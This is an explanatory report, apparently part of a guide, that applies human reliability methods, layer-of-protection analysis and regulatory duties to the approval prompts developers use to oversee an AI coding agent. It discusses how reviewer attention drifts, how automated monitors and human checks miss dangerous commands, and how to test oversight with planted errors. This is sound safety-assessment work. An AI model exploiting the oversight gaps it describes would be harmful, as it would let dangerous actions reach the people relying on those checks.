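A colleague might object that developers give most prompts little attention, and choose HEART's task type for simple tasks done quickly or with little attention, which has a base rate of 0.09. With the same three conditions, the error probability becomes 0.63, detection falls to 37%, and 15 dangerous actions run each year. Both analysts have followed the method correctly, but their results differ more than fourfold because they made different assumptions about how closely people look, which is what the estimate was meant to determine.

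### Monotony and familiarity

All three methods allow for monotony to some extent, but they mostly treat experience as a protection.

| Method | Allowance for monotony | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Doubles the error probability when the workload is very light | Gives novices up to twice the error probability of skilled staff in demanding work |
| SPAR-H | Has no separate factor | Multiplies the error probability for diagnosis by 10 for low experience and by 0.5 for high experience |
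| HEART | Multiplies by up to 1.4 for boredom, and by 1.1 for the first half hour of repetitive, undemanding work | Multiplies by up to 17 for unfamiliarity |

In the first HEART estimate, boredom at full strength lowered detection only from 90% to 86%. Rarity had a much larger effect in the visual-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, where the miss rate was about four times as high when targets were rare. The results from Anthropic's testers don't contradict the boredom multiplier, because their miss rate rose by a factor of only 1.14, from about 83% early in a session to about 95% later. The bigger discrepancy is that developers miss 14% of dangerous commands in the estimate, while the testers missed about 83% near the start.

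The allowance for experience is a more serious problem for anyone assessing an AI tool. On a simple reading of HEART, a developer who is new to the agent is unfamiliar with the task, and a year later she isn't, so her estimated detection improves. None of the methods has a factor that grows with the number of times the tool has been right. HEART's full definition of unfamiliarity also covers important situations that rarely arise, so an analyst could apply it to the dangerous prompt itself. At a proportion of 0.2, this would multiply the error probability by 4.2. But the analyst has to think of this herself, because the method includes no instruction to raise the proportion as the months pass.

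The published data offer little help. Bell, Williams and their colleagues reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources to update HEART's multipliers, and found only 180 papers that met their criteria, which included usable error counts and at least ten people per condition. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, sometimes because there was no new evidence. They added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, which makes errors about 2.4 times as likely at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. They also called for research on work with little meaning, because technology is making some jobs more boring.

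### How accurate the estimates are

Bell and Williams report that validation studies found HEART estimates "broadly correlate with known data". Williams created HEART, so their assessment isn't independent. In a British study from 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to use THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error probabilities that the researchers already knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value.

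An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to find the weakest step in a long procedure, where error probabilities range from one in ten to one in ten thousand, but it is of little use for a human check. If the true chance of missing an error is 10%, the estimate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. For the software team, that is the difference between missing one dangerous action every four years and missing all 24 every year.

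Validation has also concentrated on work unlike approving an AI tool's prompts. One of the studies that Bell and Williams cite compared the methods' predictions with how crews handled a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant simulator. A crew in an emergency knows that something is wrong, but a developer who has already approved hundreds of prompts that week has no such warning. The way the factors combine is still under examination. The NRC has funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how one of its newer methods applies the factors to error probabilities.

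Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to start with a cautious number. NRC course material advises analysts to begin with error probabilities that are deliberately too high, at least 0.1 for any single human action in an emergency. An analyst who wants to claim more than 90% reliability has to justify it with a more detailed analysis.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants often use a coarser method called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard, or layer, fails. If pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred, the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years on average. The reduction in frequency attributed to a layer is called its credit.

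Analysts commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with a 90% chance of success. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether plants do enough to make sure they achieve that rate. For the response to succeed, the instrument has to work, the alarm has to be switched on, and the operator has to know what to do and do it correctly. Stack and Delanoy, two Dow Chemical engineers, observe in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that safety teams often find it difficult to judge whether the credit is appropriate.

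Some companies give human checks no credit in their risk calculations, partly because error rates at a particular site are hard to measure, according to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011). It says that any layer of protection must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, capable of stopping the problem, kept in working order, and proven to achieve the failure probability claimed for it. The company must document all of this and audit it periodically. A later paper from the Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that people are worth including despite their mistakes, because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting a plant down unnecessarily.

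Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is strict about independence. According to a presentation by its laboratory, the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the regulator would give an operator's check no credit in the risk calculation if the operator relied on a sensor that was part of the plant's ordinary control system, or had other demands on their time.

The software team's approval prompt would do badly against these rules. The developer has other demands on her time, since she is usually trying to finish a piece of work. If she reads the agent's own description of a command instead of the command, she depends on the same source that produced the error. Nobody has proven the 90% figure. The prompt is also a poor alarm, because it appears 2,000 times a month and something is wrong only twice. An analyst who applied the rules strictly would give the developers no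 credit and include all 24 dangerous actions in the calculation.

### Controllability classes in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts human responses into classes. The engineer rates each hazard by the severity of the harm, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by whether the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm. The last rating is controllability:

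| Class | Share of drivers or others who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
| C1 | At least 99% |
| C2 | At least 90% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine how strict the equipment requirements are, on a scale from A to D. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Optimistic assumptions about how people will respond let the manufacturer build to a lower standard, as with the 737 MAX.

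The standard's guidance assumes a driver who isn't tired, holds a licence and obeys the law. It has no class for a driver who has supervised the same system for a year. The percentages describe a share of drivers rather than occasions, so a 90% rating could mean everyone fails occasionally or one driver in ten always does.

A high class is difficult to prove. The guidance accepts a test in which all 20 of 20 drivers succeed as evidence for C2, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that more than about 86% of drivers would cope. Showing 99% in the same way would take 299 drivers with no failures. The Munich simulator study found a 93% success rate, which would seem to meet C2, but it had only 45 drivers, so the true share could be as low as 84%.

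If the software team borrowed these classes, its assumed 90% detection rate would just qualify as C2, while 17% and 5% would both be C3. An assessor who chooses C3 relies very little on the human response, so a further fall in detection doesn't undermine the design. Choosing C1 means relaxing the requirements on the equipment because people are expected to respond well, and that response may not last.

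### The break-even rule

Vendors often answer worries about fading attention by pointing out that the tool is improving. Whether the improvement is large enough is a matter of arithmetic. If the tool makes N₁ errors at detection d₁, and later N₂ errors at detection d₂, the risk stays level when N₁(1 − d₁) = N₂(1 − d₂), which gives

N₂ / N₁ = (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂)

If detection falls from d₁ to d₂, the tool can make only (1 − d₁)/(1 − d₂) times as many errors as before.

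| Detection before | Detection after | Dangerous actions that run per year, out of 24 | Errors must fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12 → 22.8 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 17% | 2.4 → 19.9 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.4 → 22.8 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.24 → 2.4 | 10 |

The risk depends on the share of errors people miss, so a small drop in detection from a high level can raise it more than a large drop from a lower level. If detection falls from 99% to 90%, the share missed grows tenfold, from 1% to 10%, and the tool has to make a tenth as many errors to compensate. A fall from 50% to 5% not quite doubles the share missed, from 50% to 95%, so a tool that makes about half as many errors compensates for it. Losing a single percentage point doubles the number of errors that get through when detection starts at 99%, but adds only 2% when it starts at 50%.

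The more risk reduction an assessment credits to a human check, the more drift in that check can distort the result. If a check credited with catching a fraction d of errors catches none, the risk is 1/(1 − d) times the prediction, which is twice the prediction for a credit of 50%, ten times for 90% and a hundred times for 99%. LOPA usually credits a person's response to an alarm with 90%, which limits this error to a factor of ten.

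This exposure is measured relative to the assessment's estimate. In absolute terms, the fall from 50% to 5% is worse for the software team, because it lets through 10.8 more dangerous actions a year, compared with 2.2 more for the fall from 99% to 90%. But a team that expected 12 a year has probably kept good backups and restricted what the agent can reach, while a team that expected one every four years may have done neither.

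High detection rates are also the hardest to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the developers stop at least 90% of dangerous actions, the team must see them stop 29 in a row. At two a month, that takes more than 14 months, even if someone identifies every dangerous action afterwards. Showing 99% takes 299 in a row, or about twelve and a half years, and the developers' habits would have changed long before then. Planting dangerous commands shortens the wait, but it also raises the share of prompts that are dangerous, which may inflate the measured detection rate.

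Success can weaken a check that has earned a lot of credit. An article by Sharon Beder in the NRC's course material describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, showed damage after three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985. Because the flights succeeded anyway, managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken concluded that NASA had also begun to test and inspect less thoroughly than it had for the early launches.

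If d fell from 90% to 17% for the software team, the agent would have to propose about 2.9 dangerous actions a year instead of 24 for the risk to stay the same. The remaining dangerous actions would also have to do the same average harm and be as easy to recognise. A new version of the agent may stop proposing crude mistakes, such as deleting a folder by name, but still propose a harmless-looking script that deletes it indirectly. In that case d falls because the errors have changed, even if the developers read as carefully as ever.

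### Why two reviewers are not two independent checks

A team that doubts one reviewer may add another, but their misses often aren't independent, because some commands are hard for everyone to recognise as dangerous. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, multiplying the two rates to get 1%, or 0.24 a year, will often underestimate how many both miss.

THERP has an adjustment for this. Let k be the probability that the second reviewer misses a dangerous action when her work is independent of the first reviewer's, and let a be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The probability that she misses an action the first reviewer has missed is

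a + (1 − a)k

The analyst chooses one of five levels after considering how closely the two tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the levels give:

| Dependence | a | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss | Dangerous actions that run, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.24 |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.35 |
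| Moderate | 0.143 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.55 |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 2.4 |

With high dependence, the second reviewer cuts the risk by a little under half instead of by nine tenths. The NRC course material uses a starting value of at least 0.05 for several human errors together, which is close to the value in this row.

The values of a have no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*). Yang and Park rearranged the formula to calculate a from experiments and tried it on students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on 12 to 16 attempts, with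 only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions. If no student had failed at both actions in a pair, the estimate would be zero. The eight examples include no such pair, so they may exaggerate typical dependence. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions involved different parts of the screen.

The same formula applies to Anthropic's experiment if the automated check is the first reviewer and the tester is the second. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall but 95% of those that the automated check had missed, which gives a dependence of about 62%. This estimate is imprecise because the testers caught only 6 of the commands that the automated check let through. If two developers who each miss 10% of dangerous actions had the same dependence, 6.6% would get past both, and 1.6 dangerous actions would run each year. That is more than six times the number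 found by simply multiplying their miss rates.

Dependence can also arise when the first reviewer's decision changes the second reviewer's situation. A newer model from the NRC accounts for how a first failure affects the context of later actions. In the software team, the second reviewer might see a green tick next to a colleague's name and read faster. The team can hide the first decision until she has made her own, but this won't help if both reviewers lack the same knowledge.

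An extra person can make the first one less reliable. HEART treats having more team members than a task needs as an error-producing condition. Bell and Williams raised its multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2 after finding a study in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often when another learner was in the car. Driving tests are very different from code review, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check has an obvious reason to check less carefully. If this raised each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 30%, and dependence between them was high, the pair would let through 19.5% of dangerous actions, almost twice as many as one careful reviewer working alone.

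Dependence can also work in the other direction, with one person's error making another's success more likely. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, compare THERP with probability theory, which also covers this kind of dependence. A database specialist and a security specialist might come close to it, since each would be good at spotting what the other overlooks. THERP's five levels don't cover such a pair, so the team would have to show the benefit by planting database and security errors and counting how many get past both people.

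### Writing the assumption down

"A developer reviews every action" is a common way to describe a human check, and nobody could show it to be wrong by measuring anything. A usable human factors assumption has five parts: the claim, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence, the range over time, and what happens if it fails. The software team's could look like this:

| Part | What to write | Entry for the software team |
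|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who stops what share of which errors, and by when | The developer at the keyboard refuses at least 5% of dangerous commands before they run |
| Conditions | What has to be true for the claim to hold | Approval prompts are on for every command; the prompt shows the full command; the agent proposes about 2,000 actions a month, about 2 of them dangerous; the developer can read the command language |
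| Evidence | Who measured it, on whom, and how closely that resembles the work | One experiment by the agent's vendor with 1,053 paid testers who were not working on their own projects; no measurement of this team yet |
| Range over time | The highest and lowest plausible values, and which one the calculation uses | About 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts; unknown after months of use; the calculation uses 5%, so 22.8 dangerous actions run each year |
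| Worst case | The result if people catch nothing | 24 dangerous actions run each year; each can destroy up to one day's work, because the agent can't reach customer data and an independent system makes a backup every night |

The conditions limit where the number applies. If the team turns off prompts for some commands or the vendor replaces the agent, the evidence no longer supports the 5%, and someone has to revise the entry. The conditions also include the tool's error rate, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

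The team can estimate the refusal rate by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and counting how many developers refuse. If they refuse 17 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 11% and 26%, which rules out 90%. The team would have this result in weeks. A second round six months later, with the same kinds of command, would begin to show how the rate changes over time.

The range should cover differences between developers as well as changes over time. If half the developers stop 30% of dangerous actions and the other half stop 4%, the average of 17% is not accurate for any of them. The number of dangerous actions that run each year would then depend on which developers supervise the riskiest work.

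In this example, the worst case matters more than the claim. The agent runs 22.8 dangerous actions a year with the developers' check and 24 without it, so the team would be unwise to spend much effort arguing over whether the right figure is 5% or 8%. Keeping the agent away from customer data reduces the harm from every dangerous action, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The team could also add an automated check that screens actions before the developers see them. If it blocked 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in the experiment, 2.6 a year would reach the developers. They would catch about 5% of those, so 2.5 would run. This is close to the original assessment's figure, but nearly all of the reduction now comes from the software. The team would need its own evidence for the 89%, because the estimate could be wrong by nearly as much as it was when the developers were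 assumed to catch 90%.

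## How to keep the assumptions current as users, rules and society change

The software team's entry is right only while its conditions hold. Over a year, the agent will ask for approval about 24,000 times, the vendor may replace the model behind it, and some of the developers will probably leave. Someone has to notice when one of these changes makes the number wrong. Laws and standards increasingly require companies to keep their risk assessments up to date, but they require little evidence about whether people are still paying attention.

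### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides its duties between providers, which develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. For software that ranks job applicants, the provider is the company that makes it and the deployer is the employer.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse |
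| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release |

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" with regular review and updating. Providers must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Approving a tool's output without reading it arguably counts as such misuse, since decades of research have made it easy to foresee.

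Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could presumably meet this duty with a warning in the manual, but that would be a weak safeguard. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who allows ten seconds per case may contribute more to the bias than anything in the software.

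The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26 also requires employers to choose competent reviewers and give them authority. But a competent reviewer with full authority can still stop reading what she is supposed to review, and Article 26 doesn't require the employer to check whether she has.

The best legal argument for measuring attention comes from Article 72, which requires providers to gather data that let them evaluate whether a high-risk system still complies with the Act's requirements for such systems. Effective human oversight is one of those requirements, so a provider might need data on whether people still catch the system's errors. However, Article 14 only requires a design that people *can* oversee effectively, so the provider could reply that its design complies even if nobody is watching.

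Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. These dates cover Articles 9, 14 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so its date apparently hasn't moved, but a provider has little to evaluate until the requirements apply.

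### Guidance that asks for evidence

The AI Act has no equivalent of the 737 MAX statute, which requires validated assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS argues that the design of human oversight should be based on empirical evidence. It recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system's decisions, and "awareness checkpoints", which are short tasks or simulated faults that show whether an operator is still following what the system does. The recommendations are not legally binding and set no pass mark.

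The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it define, assess and document how people oversee a system and how proficient its operators are, but they decide whether and how often to measure attention. *Iterative risk management*, a vendor guide from Standard Intelligence, suggests attaching each function to an existing routine, such as a design review or a change request. That would at least make someone reconsider the human check whenever the tool changes.

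ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls work. A manufacturer that counts a radiologist's check as a risk control should therefore have evidence that the check catches errors. The standard also requires manufacturers to collect information after release and review whether the risk is still acceptable. But it doesn't specifically require them to test users' attention again, so a manufacturer could rely on a single pre-launch study until complaints suggested a problem.

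### An assessment designed to be repeated

Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the main claim holds only if its supporting claims and stated assumptions are true. One template in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has engineers show separately that the system meets its requirements at deployment and that it will continue to meet them. If the safety case relies on a human check, evidence from the first month supports only the claim about deployment.

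*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) offers a way to keep the evidence about people up to date. It starts from the premise that wrong assumptions about how people interact with a system often lead to breakdowns, and that some assumptions made during design will prove false in operation.

The process uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. An assessor uses them to examine how design features help people anticipate what the system will do and stay in control of it in a range of scenarios. This reveals the assumptions about people built into the design, and the assessor documents the context in which each one holds.

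In one scenario for the software team, an agent might ask to run a script with a harmless name. If the prompt shows the name but not the contents, the developer can't tell that the script will delete a database, however carefully she reads. The claim that she refuses dangerous commands would then need the added condition that the prompt shows what the script does.

Post and colleagues intend assessors to repeat the process in step with the safety case to update its evidence, and also outside that schedule to detect signals that the case needs revising. The software team might schedule a review every six months, but it shouldn't wait for the next one if the vendor replaces the model or changes a default setting, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default. A near miss or a decision to give the agent access to new systems would also justify an early review.

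An assessor can only update assumptions that someone has identified. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes a method that could help find them. The analyst draws a diagram of who does what, marks every point where a person and the system interact, and uses a general list to classify the ways each interaction could fail. She then adapts the list to the application and traces the causes and effects of each failure. For the coding agent, the analyst might find that the nightly backup also depends on someone reading the email that reports a failure.

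### Indicators that an assumption has lapsed

Unscheduled reviews depend on having indicators to monitor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking safety claims to live metrics, and a company that uses an AI tool usually has some data it could use for this. None of the obvious indicators is conclusive, because each can change for reasons unrelated to attention.

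| Indicator | Worrying change | What else could explain it | When to revise the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises | Better output, easier work | Reviewers reject too few outputs to be catching the assumed share of errors |
| Review time | Falls, or stops rising with length and difficulty | Practice, a clearer display | Many approvals come sooner than anyone could have read the output |
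| Planted errors caught | Falls | Harder or unfamiliar planted errors | Catches fall below a limit set in advance |
| Skill without the tool | Falls | Less effort, a harder test, staff turnover | Reviewers no longer recognise errors that the assessment expects them to catch |

**Approval rate.** An approval rate becomes much more useful alongside an audit. Let r be the share of outputs that reviewers reject, and e the share that were wrong before review, according to an independent audit of a random sample. Even if every rejected output was an error, the detection probability D can't exceed

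r / e

If an audit finds that 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 1% of outputs, they catch at most 20% of the errors. A risk assessment that assumes they catch 70% needs revising, whatever their reasons for approving the rest. This limit is less useful when reviewers reject many outputs as a matter of taste, because the rejection rate may then exceed the error rate even if they miss most of the errors.

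An audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. We can't judge from this rate how well the officers corrected the system's errors unless we also know how often it was wrong. If it was wrong in 10% of cases, they corrected at most half of its errors, but if it was wrong in 2%, they could have corrected all of them.

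A company should compare the time reviewers spend on each item with its length and difficulty. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word letter, so a clerk who approves letters of that length in 15 seconds isn't reading them in full, though she may be looking only at the parts that tend to be wrong. A clerk whose average has fallen from 60 seconds to 30 may have become more efficient, particularly if she still spends longer on difficult letters. If she now spends 15 seconds on every letter, long or short, she has probably stopped adjusting her effort to the work.

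**Planted errors.** Planted errors measure detection most directly. Before running the test, the company should decide what result would be unacceptable, based on the harm it can tolerate. If the tool makes N errors a month and at most T may get through, then D must be at least

1 − T / N

The minimum share of errors that people must catch has to be updated whenever the tool's error rate changes. If an insurer's tool writes 200 wrong letters a month and at most 80 may reach customers, its clerks must stop at least 60% of them. If the vendor halves the errors to 100, the clerks need to stop only 20%. If an update instead doubles the errors to 400, they need to stop 80%.

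The insurer's assessment assumes that clerks catch 70% of errors. Each quarter, the insurer plants 50 errors and reviews the assumption if clerks catch 28 or fewer.

| True share of errors caught | Chance that one round triggers a review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 84% |

A single round will probably reveal a large decline but miss a smaller one. If detection has dropped to 60%, four rounds have about an 80% chance of triggering a review at least once. If nothing has changed, there is still a roughly 10% chance of a false alarm each year. The insurer also has to keep the planted errors equally hard to spot from round to round, because otherwise the detection rate could change even when people's attention hasn't.

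Tests of how well staff work without the tool are slower and more expensive, so they suit a yearly schedule better. The company should report newcomers' results separately, because replacing experienced staff with beginners can lower the average score even if nobody has lost skill. In that case, the risk assessment would still need revising, but the remedy would be training rather than practice.

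Measuring people can also change how they behave. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks said that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. At the same workshop, Tara Behrend described students in an AI-based surgical training programme who performed unnaturally because they feared the system would record their mistakes. Reviewers whose bonus depends on rejecting outputs can earn it by rejecting harmless ones. Companies should therefore use these indicators to revise the assessment, and be wary of using them to rank staff.

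### How averages hide drift

A company can collect the right data and still miss a change if it averages over all users. The table shows how, using rounded figures from Anthropic's records of sessions that ran without manual approval. It assumes every user has the same number of sessions.

| Situation | Newcomers | Experienced users | Average share of sessions auto-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 people at 20% | 100 people at 40% | 30% |
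| 200 newcomers join | 300 people at 20% | 100 people at 40% | 25% |
| Then both groups auto-approve a fifth more | 300 people at 24% | 100 people at 48% | 30% |

When newcomers double the number of users, the average share of sessions approved automatically falls from 30% to 25%, although no user has become more careful. When both groups then start to approve more of their sessions this way, the average returns to 30%. People at every level of experience are now checking less, but a manager who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that nothing had changed.

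When growth stops, the average can rise instead. If the 300 newcomers in the second row all gain experience and nobody new joins, it rises from 25% to 40%, even though these people behave just as earlier users did at the same stage. Residual risk has still increased, although the company hasn't discovered a new problem.

To separate these effects, a company can group people by when they started and follow each group over time. It can then compare this year's newcomers with last year's and see how each group changes as it gains experience. For the risk calculation, the company still has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of the dangerous actions.

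### When people respond to a safeguard

People also change their behaviour because a safeguard exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the safety features US law had required in cars since the 1960s had not reduced road deaths. In his analysis, better-protected drivers took more risks, and additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed a general theory, risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to return to the level of risk they are willing to accept.

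Later evidence doesn't support the idea that people fully offset safety measures by taking more risks. In a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives among people in cars, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. US road deaths per mile have also fallen by about three quarters since the mid-1960s, though better roads and medical care contributed. Some safeguards do seem to change behaviour. In an experiment with Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes every time they stop, but rarely think about a seat belt once it is on.

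The software team can work out how much of a safeguard's benefit it could lose this way. Suppose the agent proposes 24 dangerous actions a year and the developers stop half, so 12 run. A filter that blocks 80% would leave 4.8, and the developers would stop half of those, so 2.4 would run. If the filter makes the developers stop checking altogether, all 4.8 would run. The team would lose a quarter of the improvement it expected but still be much safer than before.

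The developers would lose the whole benefit only if they also used the agent more dangerously, until it proposed 60 dangerous actions a year. This could happen if they trusted the filter enough to give the agent access to systems they had previously kept out of its reach. An assessor who watches only how carefully people check will miss this change, so recording what they use the tool for as well would help.

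### Drift in organisations

Managers contribute to the problem as well as individual habits, because they decide how much time people have to check and what happens when they object. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place inside three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third an accident happens. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. They usually can't see how close they are to an accident, because each small saving seems to work.

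A company that uses an AI tool might double the number of cases per reviewer, then stop requiring written reasons for approvals, then let reviewers approve in batches. Each change may look harmless compared with the previous month's procedure. Comparing the current procedure with the one in the original risk assessment shows the total change. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and help people learn to cope near it, rather than campaign for more care. Planting errors in the cases can do some of this, because it shows reviewers what they miss before anyone is harmed.

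The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the *normalization of deviance*, in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. NASA formally accepted the O-ring damage each time it recurred, so the damage could come to seem normal without anyone breaking a rule. Rasmussen's pressures might make an organisation drift, and Vaughan's account explains why its own reviews may fail to stop it. A review committee that compares this quarter's missed errors only with last quarter's can approve a steady rise, because each increase is small.

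Two public programmes described by the EDPS show how an organisation can disable a human check. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisors could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, internal policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review.

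Some of these employees may have recognised wrong decisions. The managers who prohibited overrides lowered the chance that a person acts (A in the model D = L × R × A). Training people to pay attention wouldn't raise it. An assessor can look for this problem by asking reviewers what happened the last time they overruled the tool.

The effects can also continue after the people involved have left. At the National Academies workshop, Hatim Rahman said that routine use of AI can reduce contact between colleagues and make them rely too much on its output. Together, these changes can break down the oversight of decisions and the passing on of expertise, he said. A new employee who asks the tool instead of a colleague may never hear about the errors that colleague learned to look for.

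### How lifts lost their operators

Societies have given up human checks before. Early passenger lifts had an operator who controlled the car, lined it up with the floor and closed the doors. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but large American buildings commonly kept operators for another fifty years, partly because passengers felt uneasy without them. In 1945 a strike by lift operators and other building workers disrupted business across New York and gave building owners another reason to automate. Otis installed a fully automatic system in a Dallas office building in 1950, and operators gradually disappeared.

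Other safeguards made the lift operator's attention unnecessary, so passengers did not have to take over the operator's checks. Interlocks stop a lift from moving with its doors open, mechanical brakes stop it from falling, and inspectors test the equipment. The human factors assumption changed from "an operator will notice that the doors are open" to the less demanding "a passenger can press the alarm button".

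AI tools could follow the same path where other safeguards are enough. But a lift has a narrow task and relatively few dangerous ways to fail, which engineers understand well. A coding agent can do almost anything its permissions allow, and an update can change how it fails. The public's growing comfort with lifts also wasn't evidence that they were safe, because people would probably have got used to somewhat less safe lifts too.

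### More use, less stated trust

The use of AI has spread faster than trust in it. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen as use increased.

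Programmers show a similar pattern. In Stack Overflow's annual developer surveys, the share using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%.

These users are more sceptical, but they don't necessarily check more carefully. In the KPMG survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. People may trust AI less because they have seen more of its mistakes, which would make their trust better calibrated, but neither survey measured how many mistakes they catch. When public trust falls, a risk assessor should measure the detection probability again rather than assume it has risen.

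### Relaxing a check or tightening it

If a tool has become much more reliable, its users have good reason to check it less. Reviewers could spend their time on the outputs that still need checking, and people who see fewer unnecessary prompts may respond better to the remaining ones. The insurer in the earlier example can tolerate 80 wrong letters a month out of 10,000. Once the tool produces fewer wrong letters than that, the company stays within its limit even if nobody checks them.

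The company still has to show that the tool is this reliable. If an audit of 373 randomly chosen letters finds no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.8%, or 80 in 10,000. But a tool that makes 40 errors a month, half that rate, would pass this audit only 22% of the time, so the insurer should plan to audit more letters and allow for a few errors. The auditor must also be able to recognise the errors, and the audit's result no longer applies once the vendor changes the tool.

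After relaxing the check, the company can keep reviewing a sample of cases. The EDPS warns that a sample often reveals harm only after it has occurred, and that people whose cases aren't sampled may suffer errors nobody notices. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. It also recommends samples that represent different groups of people, because a tool with a low average error rate may still fail one group often.

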